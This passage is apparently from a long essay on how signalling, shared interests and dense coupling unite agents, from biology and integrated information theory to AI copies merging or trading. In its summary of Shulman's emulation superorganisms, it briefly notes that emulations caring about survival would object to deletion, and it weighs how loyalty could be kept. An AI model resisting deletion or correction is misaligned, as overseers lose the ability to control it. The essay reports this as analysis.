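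Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that biologists misunderstood what Grafen had shown. To see why, suppose that any male gains 10 units of benefit from a long tail, but that a healthy male loses 4 units by growing one and a sick male loses 12. Healthy males will grow long tails and sick males will not. The tail would be just as reliable if healthy males lost nothing and sick males still lost 12. If both lost 4, they would all grow long tails, and tail length would not indicate a male's health. Honesty depends on whether a sick male would lose more by cheating than he would gain, so a loss to honest males is neither necessary nor sufficient.

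Zahavi thought that signals evolve to be wasteful because waste guarantees honesty. Penn and Számadó reply that in Grafen's model each male puts as much into the signal as is worthwhile for a male in his condition, and selection keeps the loss of fitness as low as possible. They conclude that Zahavi's handicap principle has no theoretical or empirical support and that biologists should abandon it. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022) tested both explanations in an experiment with human participants and supported the one based on trade-offs that differ between high-quality and low-quality senders.

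Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom showed in 2001 that honest signals don't have to burden the sender, even when interests conflict, as long as dishonest ones do. They applied this to human language, where words take almost no effort to say but people who discover a lie can punish the speaker or stop listening. This lets people talk usefully even if they want somewhat different things, which complicates the claim that common interest has to come before communication. Punishing liars usually requires some communication too, because the victims have to discover the lie and warn others.

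Conflicting interests may still explain why other animals have no language. Wacewicz (2021), in *Why Are no Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?*, agrees with the birdsong researcher Michael Beecher that many species seem clever enough for at least a simple language but don't have sufficiently aligned interests. This is plausible but hard to test, since humans are the only species with language to compare them with.

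Some signals are honest because they are impossible to fake. A tiger that scratches a tree as high as it can reach shows how big it is, and a small tiger cannot leave the same mark. Economists study a similar case, in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this case with cheap talk. Suppose the flood adviser can either show the government the real measurements or show it nothing. When the risk is at its highest, the adviser will want to prove it. A government that sees no measurements will then conclude that the risk is below the highest level, which gives the adviser a reason to show the next-highest measurements too. The same reasoning applies to each lower level of risk, so the adviser ends up revealing everything.

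The government and the adviser still disagree as much as before, so conflict does not rule out full communication. But the government has to be able to check the adviser's messages. AI systems that could inspect each other's code might be able to communicate this way.

Relatedness can also keep signals honest. John Maynard Smith explored this in the Sir Philip Sidney game, named after an English poet said to have given his water to another wounded soldier. One player has water, and the other may be thirsty. Only the second player knows whether they are thirsty, and they can ask for the water or stay silent.

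Suppose the players are full brothers. Giving the water away lowers the owner's chance of survival by 20 percentage points. It raises a thirsty brother's chance by 60 points, but that of a brother who is not thirsty by only 8. The owner should give water to a thirsty brother, because half of 60 is more than 20. A brother who is not thirsty should not ask for it, because he would gain 8 points but lose half of 20, or 10, through the harm to the owner. His silence is honest even though asking does not itself lower his chance of survival. Between strangers, the owner would lose 20 points and get nothing back, so no request would succeed.

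Relatedness may not be enough by itself to keep the brothers honest. If the brother who is not thirsty stood to gain 15 points instead of 8, he would be better off asking. A 6-point penalty for asking would stop him, but it would not stop a thirsty brother, who has much more to gain. The penalty is the same for both, and the difference in benefit keeps them honest.

Partial honesty may be more common than either full honesty or none. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated evolution in the Sir Philip Sidney game. When evolution could produce either the costly signals that Zahavi had in mind or a mixture of honesty and deception, it was far more likely to produce the mixture.

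Relatedness changes what each player has reason to want. Signalling costs, punishment and proof remove the incentive to lie, but they can leave the players' other interests unchanged. Two rival companies, for example, can exchange audited accounts for decades and remain rivals. So honest communication does not always require shared interests, and a group can communicate honestly without being any closer to becoming one agent.

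### Measuring common interest across many games

Sobel and Crawford's sender always wants slightly more than the receiver does, but interests can differ in other ways. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, examined a much wider range of cases. In each of their games, the world is in one of three equally likely states. The sender sees the state and sends one of three free signals, and the receiver chooses one of three acts. Each player's payoff for each act in each state is a whole number from 0 to 99, drawn at random.

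They then measured how far the two players' interests agreed. For each state, they counted the pairs of acts that the players ranked in opposite orders. They averaged these counts over the three states and rescaled the average to give a measure, C, which is 1 if the players rank the acts identically in every state and 0 if their rankings are exactly reversed. For each level of C, they took 1,500 games and searched for equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy. They classed a game as informative if it had an equilibrium in which the receiver's acts depended at least partly on the true state.

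The share of informative games rose steadily with C. It did not reach 100% even when the players agreed completely, because in about one in nine of those games the same act was best in every state, so the receiver did not need to know the state. A few games were informative even when C was zero. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez give the example below, with the sender's payoff first in each pair.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
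|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Act 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Act 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

In every column, one player's favorite act is the other's least favorite. But suppose the sender gives a red signal in state 1 and a blue one in state 3, and tosses a coin to choose between them in state 2. The receiver responds to red with act 1, and to blue with act 2 two-thirds of the time and act 3 otherwise.

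Neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. A receiver who sees red does best on average by choosing act 1. Act 3 would give the receiver 6 instead of 5 in state 1, but one red signal in three comes from state 2, where act 3 gives nothing and act 1 gives 4. In state 1, the sender gets 5 by showing red and would average only 4 by showing blue. With these strategies, the receiver's acts carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58.

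This does not mean that players with opposed interests can usually communicate. C depends only on the order of the players' preferences, and in state 1 a compromise gives each player 5 out of a possible 6. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez tried a stricter measure that partly accounts for this and still found games with informative signals when the measure was zero. But they do not claim that such games exist where one player's gain is always the other's loss. The equilibrium in the example is also fragile, because the receiver could respond to blue with act 1 without lowering its payoff, and the signals would then have no effect. The existence of an equilibrium also does not show that evolution would reach it.

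A little common interest can be enough for some communication, though only in a small minority of games. There is no threshold below which communication is impossible and above which it is easy. If limited communication helps the partners find new ways to benefit each other, their interests might move closer together and allow more of it. Communication and common interest could then grow together, without one having to be complete before the other begins. These games cannot show whether this happens, because their payoffs never change.

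### Communication between members who agree

Payoffs in the cheap-talk model are fixed, so messages cannot change what anyone wants. However long the adviser talks, the adviser and the government still want different levels of spending. Talk therefore does not align interests in the model, but we cannot conclude from this that talk is unimportant once interests are aligned.

An example from Dean's lectures shows how much difference even one word can make. Each villager must decide whether to join a hunt. If everyone joins, each villager gets a benefit of 1, and otherwise nobody gets anything. Each villager knows only their own cost of joining, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.1, so there is a small chance that it exceeds the benefit.

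 A villager whose cost is above 1 would lose by hunting even if everyone else came.

If the villagers cannot talk, nobody hunts. Each knows that some of the others may have costs above 1, so the hunt might fail. Joining is therefore worthwhile only for villagers whose costs are somewhat below 1, which makes the hunt even less likely to succeed, and so on until nobody goes. Suppose instead that each villager can first say yes or no. Those with costs of 1 or less say yes, and they all hunt if everyone has said yes, so nobody gains by lying. With five villagers, the hunt then goes ahead about 62% of the time.

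Agents with the same interests still need a shared code, and they may have to learn it. Blume, Lai and Lim describe an experiment in which senders and receivers had the same interests, but each player saw the available messages under different symbols, so no message had an obvious meaning. The messages conveyed nothing at first, but by the twentieth and last round they identified the state every time. In another experiment, which had three states and gave players no information about how other pairs had played, only three of ten groups developed a complete code.

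Weber and Camerer tested what happens when two groups merge. Pairs of people looked at the same 16 pictures of offices, and one described some of them so that the other could pick them out as quickly as possible. Over 20 rounds, each pair developed its own shorthand. One pair called a picture "Uday Rao" because somebody in it looked like a professor of that name who had taught them both. The researchers then merged the pairs by moving one member of each acquired pair into another pair. The newcomers were paid for speed like everyone else, so they had an incentive to cooperate, but they didn't know the other pair's shorthand. The merged groups were slower than the original pairs had been, and although they improved over the next ten rounds, they never got back to the speed reached before the merger.

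## The view that dense coupling turns many minds into one

The newcomers in Weber and Camerer's experiment had to learn their partners' shorthand because people can share thoughts only through words and other signals. Neighbouring cells in a body are often connected more directly, by gap junctions, which are channels that let ions and small molecules pass from the inside of one cell to the inside of the other. Some researchers believe that when agents share their internal states this directly, the boundary between them disappears and they become one larger agent.

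### Signals with no mark of origin

The biologist Michael Levin has developed this argument for living tissue. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, Levin (2019) defines a self as a set of parts that work together towards particular goals. He uses "goal" as engineers do, so even a thermostat has one, because it compares the temperature with a target and acts to reduce the difference. The size of a self depends on how far away, in space and time, it can measure events and try to change them. A tick can respond only to what is very close to it, while people plan decades ahead.

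Groups of cells have goals far too large for any one cell. No single cell in a tadpole could detect that an eye is on the wrong side of a jaw. Yet if researchers move the parts of a tadpole's face into the wrong places, its eyes and jaws travel along unusual paths and stop once they have formed a largely normal frog face.

According to Levin, cells come to share such goals because of how signals reach them. A hormone is detected by receptors on the outside of a cell, so the cell can treat it as coming from elsewhere and respond or not. An ion that arrives through a gap junction is already inside the cell and is identical to the ions already there, so nothing marks where it came from. If a cell's memory consists of traces of past events in its internal state, then joined cells cannot keep their memories separate. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* calls this "cellular parabiosis",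 after the surgical joining of two animals so that they share a blood supply.

Slime moulds are a simple example. A slime mould can learn to cross a salty bridge to reach food, and it remembers by storing some of the salt in its body. It can pass on what it has learned by fusing with an untrained slime mould. Once their contents have mixed, the salt does not show which of them encountered it first.

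The argument works best for states that change quickly, such as a cell's voltage. Cells also have slower memories, including the marks on DNA that Jablonka and Lamb discuss, and these do not pass through gap junctions. A cell can therefore share its voltage with its neighbours for years and remain a different type of cell from them. Levin also does not think that more sharing is always better. Cells can open and close their gap junctions, and he expects that too little sharing would leave them separate, while too much would produce a "homogenous soup" without specialised parts.

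Levin also proposes that cells connect out of greed for information, because a connected cell can detect events further away and predict them better. This differs from the view that common interests have to come first. By connecting, a cell becomes part of a larger self. In his view, a healthy body cell is just as selfish as a cancer cell, but the self it serves is the whole body. A cell that closes its gap junctions goes back to serving only itself and treats the rest of the body as surroundings to exploit.

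This implies that changing how cells communicate can cause or prevent cancer without changing their genes. Levin reports experiments on tadpoles that support both predictions. Changing the voltage of one group of cells made normal pigment cells spread through the body like a melanoma. Making the inside of cells more negatively charged prevented tumours that human cancer genes would normally have caused.

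These results are good evidence that electrical communication helps keep a body united, but weaker evidence that it could unite agents whose interests conflict, because all of a tadpole's cells come from one fertilised egg. A stronger test would be to join animals that began as separate individuals, as happens when injured comb jellies fuse.

### Blocking gap junctions in flatworms

Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (2015), Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues, including Levin, used them to test whether gap junctions affect what the cells build. They cut fragments from behind the throat of *Girardia dorotocephala*, a species with a pointed head, and kept them for three days in octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions, and then for seven in water.

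Of more than 243 fragments treated with octanol, some grew normal heads and a few grew none. Many others grew heads that looked like those of three other planarian species: rounded, triangular, or thick-necked with projections like a cat's ears. The brains of worms with rounded or triangular heads also changed shape. Fragments that regrew in water alone always produced the normal head, as did fragments treated with hexanol, a closely related chemical that does not block gap junctions effectively. Octanol had no visible effect on uncut worms.

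The researchers also compared head shapes by marking matching points on each head and measuring the distance between those points after correcting for size and rotation. A distance of zero would mean the two shapes were identical.

| Induced head | Species it looked like | Distance from that species | Distance from normal *G. dorotocephala* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick-necked | *Polycelis felina* | 0.09 | 0.40 |
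| Triangular | *Dugesia japonica* | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Rounded | *Schmidtea mediterranea* | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The thick-necked heads were clearly a close match, though the researchers measured only five of them. The rounded heads were closer to the normal heads of *D. japonica*, at 0.17, than to those of the species they were supposed to resemble. It is therefore safer to conclude that octanol changed the shape of the head than that it reliably produced the heads of other species.

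The worms returned to their normal shape within 30 days. A similar treatment has a longer-lasting effect in *D. japonica*. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes worms that grew two heads after a brief blockade. When researchers cut them again in plain water, long after the chemical had gone, the worms regrew two heads.

Both experiments support Levin's claim that the network of gap junctions helps determine what the cells are aiming for. But in most treated worms, the cells still worked together to build a complete head, though of a different shape. If gap junctions were all that united them, the cells might have stopped working together. However, the dose was low enough to keep the worms healthy, so it may have left some channels open.

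### Two brains joined by a growing number of links

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, makes a more exact prediction about when two minds would become one. The theory identifies consciousness with integrated information, a measure of how much a system's parts together specify about its states beyond what they specify separately. To calculate this quantity, written Φ (phi), researchers imagine cutting the system in two where the cut makes the least difference, and measure how much information is lost.

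The full calculation is long. Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, use a simpler version for data from observation:

Φ = I(whole now; whole next) − I(part 1 now; part 1 next) − I(part 2 now; part 2 next)

Here I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one thing provides about another. Suppose a system has two switches, and all four combinations of on and off are equally likely. At each step the switches either keep their states or swap them.

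| Chance of a swap | Bits from the whole | Bits from the two parts | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.77 | 1.43 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.38 | 1.12 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

The first and last rows give the same numbers of bits as the separate and connected switches described earlier. Φ rises smoothly in between.

According to the theory, the number of minds does not change smoothly. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, add a rule called exclusion, under which only the system with the higher Φ is conscious when two systems overlap. When two people talk, each affects the other, so the pair has a Φ above zero. But it is far lower than the Φ of either brain, so there are two minds and no third mind made up of both. Tononi and Koch give a small simulated example in which five linked groups of units each have a Φ of 0.19 and the whole has a Φ of only 0.03, so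 the theory counts five conscious systems.

Tononi and Koch then imagine a technology that directly connects two brains with more and more links. Suppose each brain has a Φ of 100, in arbitrary units. If the connected pair has a Φ of 20, or even 99, there are still two minds. When the pair's Φ passes 100, both minds disappear and a single "über-mind" replaces them. Tononi and Koch describe this as the reverse of what they expect would happen if someone gradually weakened the connections between the two halves of one brain.

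Nobody has built such a connection or calculated Φ for a human brain. The evidence for the theory comes from individual brains. When researchers stimulate a conscious person's cortex with a magnetic pulse, the pulse triggers complex, widespread activity. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, the response stays local or becomes simple and repetitive. Tononi and Koch report that, in the studies up to then, an index of this complexity fell in every person who had lost consciousness. This supports a link between integration and consciousness, but it does not test the exclusion rule, under which two minds would suddenly become one.

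Even if the prediction is right, it is about experience, not agency. Tononi and Koch argue that a network without feedback loops could in principle behave just like a person for a limited time and yet have a Φ of zero, so it would pursue goals without being conscious. They also think a light sensor connected to a one-bit memory may have a trace of experience, though it hardly has goals. Two people could therefore act as a single agent while remaining two minds.

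Tononi and Koch suspect that, under the theory, an ordinary digital computer breaks up into many tiny systems with low Φ, whatever software it runs, because each transistor connects to only a few others. If so, two AI models on such hardware could exchange all their internal states, and even become one agent, without becoming one conscious mind.

### What the individuality measures count as one

Krakauer and colleagues avoid the question of consciousness. In a 2020 version of their theory, Krakauer and colleagues define three quantities. Let S be the present state of a system, S′ its next state, and E the present state of its surroundings:

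- organismal individuality: A* = I(S′; S)
- colonial individuality: A = I(S′; S | E)
- environmental determination: nC = I(S′; E | S)

The vertical bar means "given that we already know". A* is the autonomy measure introduced earlier. A measures how much knowing the system's present state improves a prediction when its surroundings are already known, and nC measures how much knowing the surroundings improves it when the system's state is already known. A system consisting of one on/off switch, with surroundings that are also either on or off, shows how they differ.

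| What the switch does | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its own state | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Already matches unchanging surroundings | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Turns on if exactly one of the two was on | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies its surroundings | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second row resembles an organism that has adapted to its environment and carries information about it. The third row is closer to what Krakauer and colleagues call a colonial individual, such as a group of microbes, whose next state depends on ongoing interaction with its surroundings.

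To find out whether a second agent, D, belongs to the same individual, they move it from the surroundings into the system and check whether nC falls. If R is the rest of the world, then

nC of the pair = nC of the first agent − I(S′; D | S) + I(D′; R | D, S, S′).

The term after the minus sign is D's influence on the first agent, which is now internal. The last term is the rest of the world's influence through D. Joining D to the first agent therefore lowers nC if D affects that agent more than the rest of the world affects D. Two switches that always swap states meet this condition easily. Each switch alone has an nC of 1 bit and an A* of zero, while the pair has an nC of zero and an A* of 2 bits.

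On this test, dense communication can turn two individuals into one, because it increases their influence on each other, which becomes internal when they are treated as one system. But the individual can also keep expanding, because A, like A*, never falls as the system grows. Once the system includes everything, nothing outside is left to affect it. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that exact boundaries would require some penalty for size, which they do not supply. They say they are offering different "windows" on individuality instead of one best division. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies their idea with a stricter rule, under which a set of species counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and adding anything else makes the prediction worse.

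### Integrated information in human groups

Engel and Malone calculated Φ for groups of people to see whether it predicts how well the groups work together. They reused data on 68 groups of four that had solved puzzles, brainstormed and copied text, either face to face or by text chat. For the groups that met in person, software recorded who was speaking in each fifth of a second. The researchers then measured how well the pattern of speakers predicted the pattern two seconds later, beyond what smaller parts of the group predicted.

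Groups with higher Φ did better across the tasks. The correlation was 0.37, so Φ accounted for about 14% of the differences in performance. Without one extreme group, the correlation fell to 0.29. In a second study, of 999 Wikipedia articles, groups of editors with higher Φ tended to produce better articles. In a third study, Φ rose over six years in samples of computers exchanging data on the internet.

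The data covered only who was active and when, so a heated argument and a productive discussion with the same pattern of turns would get the same Φ score. Engel and Malone also say that simpler measures might predict performance just as well. Their results suggest that Φ captures something useful about collaboration, but not that the better groups were closer to being single agents. Researchers have since applied related measures to teams of language models, where the same difficulty arises.

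Computing Φ is hard even for groups of this size. There are 8,191 ways to divide 14 editors in two, and 14 was the largest number for which Engel and Malone could try every division. For 100 computers there are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways. For larger groups they treated each member as a separate part. This gave higher values, but in small groups those values correlated strongly (0.83) with the full calculation. In the internet study, two-thirds of the calculations at first gave no value or an impossible one, so the researchers removed the least variable computers and tried again.

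The measured amount of integration also depends on the formula used. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared six versions of the measure on simulated networks of eight units and found that no two agreed consistently. According to *The Problem with Phi*, the calculation has changed with each new version of the theory, although the basic definition has not.

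Φ can even depend on how we divide the same system into parts. If the parts are the two switches that always swap states, Φ is 2 bits. If we instead treat the two states as the parts and follow them as they move between the switches, each stays the same forever and never affects the other, so Φ is zero. Tononi and Koch answer that the parts must be real physical elements, and that where there is still a choice of scale, the right scale is the one with the highest Φ. This settles the matter in principle, but nobody can carry out the search for that scale in a brain or a company.

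### Coupling between opponents

A system can score high on the formulas above even when its parts are in conflict, because none of the formulas contains a term for what the parts want. Two chess players, for example, want opposite results, but each move depends on the one before, and anyone who wants to predict the game needs to know what both players are doing.

Parts that do the same thing do not automatically score high on these measures. Two switches that always match and never change score −1 bit on Engel and Malone's formula, because it counts their one shared bit once for the whole and twice for the parts. (In the original theory, Φ cannot be negative.) Brain cells fire together during an epileptic seizure, and Tononi and Koch expect Φ to be low then, which fits with people losing consciousness. The theory can therefore distinguish integration from synchrony, but not from a shared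 goal.

A virus, for example, carries only a small part of what it needs to reproduce and takes the rest from the cell it infects. Krakauer and colleagues describe it as one small part of a "chimerical individual" that also includes the cell's machinery. This makes sense as an account of where the information is. But the virus often kills the cell, and by the evolutionary standard, two things with such different interests are very far from being a single organism.

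Levin's definition handles this case better because it is based directly on goals. Researchers can disturb a system and see whether its parts work together to restore a particular state, as those of the tadpole's face do. A cell and a virus would fail that test, at least for the goal of keeping the cell alive. Levin accepts that parts of a healthy body can work against each other, citing the 19th-century embryologist Wilhelm Roux, who wrote of a struggle between the parts of an embryo, but he still regards the body as a self. In his view, smaller selves persist inside larger ones, and each keeps its own identity only to the extent that it restricts what flows in from its neighbours.

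Levin disagrees with integrated information theory about whether smaller minds survive when a larger one forms. The published version of *Consciousness* allows several minds in one brain only if they do not overlap, so a larger mind replaces the smaller ones it is made of. Levin, like Krakauer and colleagues, holds that a larger individual can form while its members remain individuals. On this view, close coupling need not end conflict, because the members can still have aims of their own.

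Krakauer and colleagues suggest how coupling could still lead to common interests. A group that holds together for a long time might eventually develop a way to reproduce as a unit, and natural selection could then act on the group. Integration would come before shared reproductive interests, the reverse of the order that Bourke and West's group propose. This may be possible, but Krakauer and colleagues offer it only as a fair assumption, and they don't explain what would stop the members from exploiting one another in the meantime.

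## The dispute over whether AI systems can merge more easily than organisms

Agents that become closely connected while their interests still conflict can exploit one another, as a virus exploits a cell. Copies of an AI model might avoid this problem, because they may start with the same goals and can exchange far more information than animals can. For these reasons, several writers expect AI systems to merge much more easily than organisms did. They disagree about whether shared goals or rich communication would unite the systems, and critics doubt that either would be enough.

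### Copies that pool what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, emphasises how much information digital systems can exchange. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he contrasts digital computers with hardware that works more like a brain. A brain-like machine's knowledge depends on the peculiarities of its own parts, so it is lost when the machine stops working. A newer machine can learn from it only by imitating its outputs, which Hinton likens to education and calls slow and painful.

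Digital computers can run exactly the same model on many machines. Thousands of copies can each train on different data, compute a change to their weights, and then all apply the average change. If one copy computes an increase of 0.04 to a weight of 0.50 and another computes a decrease of 0.02, both set it to 0.51. Hinton compares this to a thousand students who each take a different course and all end up knowing what all the courses taught.

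CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton's estimate that copies with a trillion connections share about a trillion bits in each exchange. Hinton puts a sentence at roughly 100 bits, so one exchange is equivalent to about 10 billion sentences. A person saying one sentence every five seconds without stopping would need about 1,600 years to say that many.

But a trillion bits measures the size of the message, much of which may be useless to the copies that receive it. The copies also start out identical, and averaging keeps them that way. Hinton therefore explains well how one model can learn in many places at once, but not how two different models could become one.

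A model's goals also depend on its weights, so averaging the copies' weights should keep their goals alike, whatever those goals are. Hinton suggests that digital intelligences should be less prone to wars because they are immortal and did not evolve. But those traits would not settle a conflict between two models that developers had trained for opposing purposes.

### Copies that share motives

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects emulations to unite mainly because they share motives. An emulation is a hypothetical program that would imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. A company could save an emulation when it was most alert, make a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold, because no copy would work while tired or bored.

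An emulation that cared about its own survival would object to being deleted. Shulman therefore expects competition to favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. If copying is cheap, companies will keep making workers until their wages fall to the cost of the computers they run on. Even a modest productivity advantage would then let one family of copies outbid the others for hardware.

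Shulman gives several reasons why some emulations might accept deletion. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere. Someone with that view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a night out. Others might accept it the way soldiers accept the risk of death. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would want those copies to care about each other, since it would care about all of them equally.

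A company could also test a saved emulation's loyalties thoroughly, by putting copies in staged situations and examining their software. All later copies would start with the same motives. Experience might change those motives, but members of a superorganism could agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced with fresh copies of the saved version. Animal bodies similarly start again from a single fertilised egg in each generation.

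This puts Shulman close to the biologists who think that shared interests come first. The copies would work together because they wanted the same things, and they would not need an unusually rich way of communicating. Returning a copy to its saved state keeps it loyal but erases whatever it has learned, whereas Hinton's copies become more capable by keeping their experience. Shulman's scheme lets a company save a new version after a copy has learned something useful, but the company would presumably have to test the new version's loyalties as well.

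### A company run by one mind

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines an AI that copies itself and communicates constantly with its copies. This "mega-Sundar", an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself, so that one mind could review every product and answer every customer. It would also keep creating smaller, specialised copies and reabsorbing what they had learned. The copies could send back this knowledge as written summaries, as activations, or through direct changes to the central model's weights.

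Patel expects the boundary between the copies to blur and miscommunication almost to disappear, though the essay gives this picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right. In a later interview with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had helped develop the essay, Patel said that incentives are a smaller problem in large companies than bandwidth and information sharing. Erdil agreed, but added that human companies may need a coherent vision partly because their employees' incentives differ. If so, better communication in a human company partly makes up for conflicting interests, and it might matter less among copies without such conflicts.

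Some people who expect AIs to merge think human minds stay separate because skulls keep brains from exchanging much information with each other. Each brain therefore has to contain everything a person needs for perceiving, remembering, planning and choosing goals. AI systems have fast connections from the beginning, so they could keep these abilities in separate modules and load each one only when a task required it.

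On this account, many AI systems might never be complete agents. A module that could not choose its goals, control its own resources or decide how to update itself would depend on the larger system much as a liver cell depends on the body. That comes close to the mutual dependence that West and colleagues require for a transition in individuality. The claim that these systems would not be complete agents is also the most speculative part of the case, since a system made of shared modules could still contain several controllers with different goals.

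### Hanson's reply to Shulman

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson says he thinks Shulman exaggerates both how easy it is to share values and how much sharing them would achieve. He points out that organisms and human organisations share values much more successfully on a small scale. For example, loyalty is usually stronger in a team than in a nation. If larger groups could easily get the same benefits, we might expect to see more of them.

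Hanson also argues that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly. The language models in *TeamGym* shared a single payoff, yet they did much worse when the researchers divided the facts among them. Copies with identical goals would also have to find out what the others knew and decide who should do what.

Shulman's proposal seems to assume that a mind's values are like a small file, which a company could copy unchanged into every part of a large system. Hanson doubts that we can separate values from the rest of a mind so neatly. If they are mixed up with skills and beliefs, then copies that adapt to different circumstances may develop different values. Finding and correcting these differences could take a lot of work.

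The copies may not be easy to recombine either. If one copy spends years on contract law and another on chip design, Hanson thinks there may be no easy way to merge them into a mind with both sets of skills. A company could avoid the problem by using only short-lived copies of one central version, but it would lose much of the benefit of specialising. For example, suppose the lawyer scores 95 at law and 40 at chip design, the designer has the opposite scores, and a generalist scores 80 at both. The generalist has the best average, but each specialist is better at its own job.

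This partly explains why Hanson and Hinton reach such different conclusions about merging. The copies Hinton describes combine their changes continually, so they never have time to grow apart, while those Hanson describes adapt separately before merging. Experiments are needed to find out how far apart two models can grow before averaging their weights stops working.

Hanson suggests instead that copies remain separate and cooperate through property, contracts and trade. Before being copied, an emulation could agree to the terms of the copy's life. The copy would start with certain resources, and its life would end when it could no longer pay for the computer it ran on. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect themselves from copies of other people. Hanson argues that once a legal system existed, applying it within a family of copies would take little extra effort.

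Shulman sees some of the largest gains where contracts are less helpful because nobody can enforce them. He imagines a war in which striking first would destroy the enemy but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would see this as a disaster, but a superorganism could replace its lost members with new copies. Hanson agrees that coordination can be hugely valuable in war, but says it is unclear how much of that coordination requires shared values.

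The two sides disagree less about small groups than it first appears. Hanson accepts that workers copied from the same highly trained emulation would agree on values more easily and coordinate somewhat better, but he sees no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation. His objections are therefore stronger against one all-encompassing AI than against many separate teams of copies.

### Limits on how large a merged system would grow

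Patel's essay also gives reasons to doubt that one giant AI company would take over the economy. A company that plans everything internally can lose touch with what its customers want. Patel borrows the writer Gwern Branwen's idea that such planning needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide in a market. This feedback is slower than planning, but the planners cannot bias it. A company with no competitors might lose this feedback and keep working efficiently towards the wrong result.

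Sharing everything internally may not be ideal. Patel suggests that AIs might do better to communicate in discrete symbols, like words, than to pass each other their full activations. A limit on the number of symbols would make the sender compress what it knows into its most important points. The symbols need not belong to any human language. Levin has a similar worry about cells, which he expects to become a uniform soup if they share too much.

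In the interview, Erdil guessed that central planning would probably not be the best way to run an economy of AIs, though he thought nobody had worked through the question in detail. Besiroglu said that more bandwidth would make central planning easier, but the economy would also become more complex and so harder to plan. As an example, Patel said that Apple, with its present computers, could perhaps plan the economy of ancient Uruk but not today's world economy.

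Patel relies on the economist Ronald Coase's theory that companies exist to reduce the costs of doing business, and grow when it becomes easier to coordinate work internally. But some people who expect AIs to merge acknowledge that better communication would also make it easier to obtain a capability from an outsider. Suppose a company spends $10 on coordinating a task internally and would spend $12 on arranging it with a supplier, so it does the task itself. If better communication reduces the internal cost to $2 and the supplier cost to $1, the company should switch to the supplier, which would make the company smaller.

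A large merged company could also come into conflict with its shareholders. Patel expects the AI in charge to know almost everything about the company, while the shareholders would know as little as they do now. Even if the AI's copies agreed with one another, shareholders would find it harder to tell whether the AI was serving them.

### Inspecting code and building a joint successor

AIs that do not start as copies need some way to trust partners whose interests differ. Reading each other's code might give them one.

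The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out the consequences in 2004. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players separately choose whether to cooperate. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. A promise to cooperate doesn't change this, because each player still does better by breaking it.

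Now suppose each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. A submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If B submits the same program, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects, so B gets at most 1. Neither player can do better by changing programs. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

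The players don't have to trust each other's promises or share any interest beyond preferring a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1. But the rule is fragile, because one extra space in B's program would make A's program defect. A program could instead look for a proof that the other one will cooperate. This would let differently written programs work together, but such proofs may be very hard to find for a complicated program.

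Players that can read each other's code may still have to bargain over which agreement to reach. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee for itself. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Even after the players agree, they remain two agents with their own goals, like rival companies that have signed an enforceable contract.

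The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed something closer to a true merger. Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) compares two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these problems, but it may make it harder to get managers and employees to serve the owners. Two AIs could build a third, give it a weighted average of their goals, and transfer all their information and property to it.

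Suppose two AIs are competing for one unit of resources. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning, but the fight destroys a fifth of the resources, so each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If they merge and the successor serves both goals equally, each gets 0.5. Merging is better for both because it avoids destroying that fifth.

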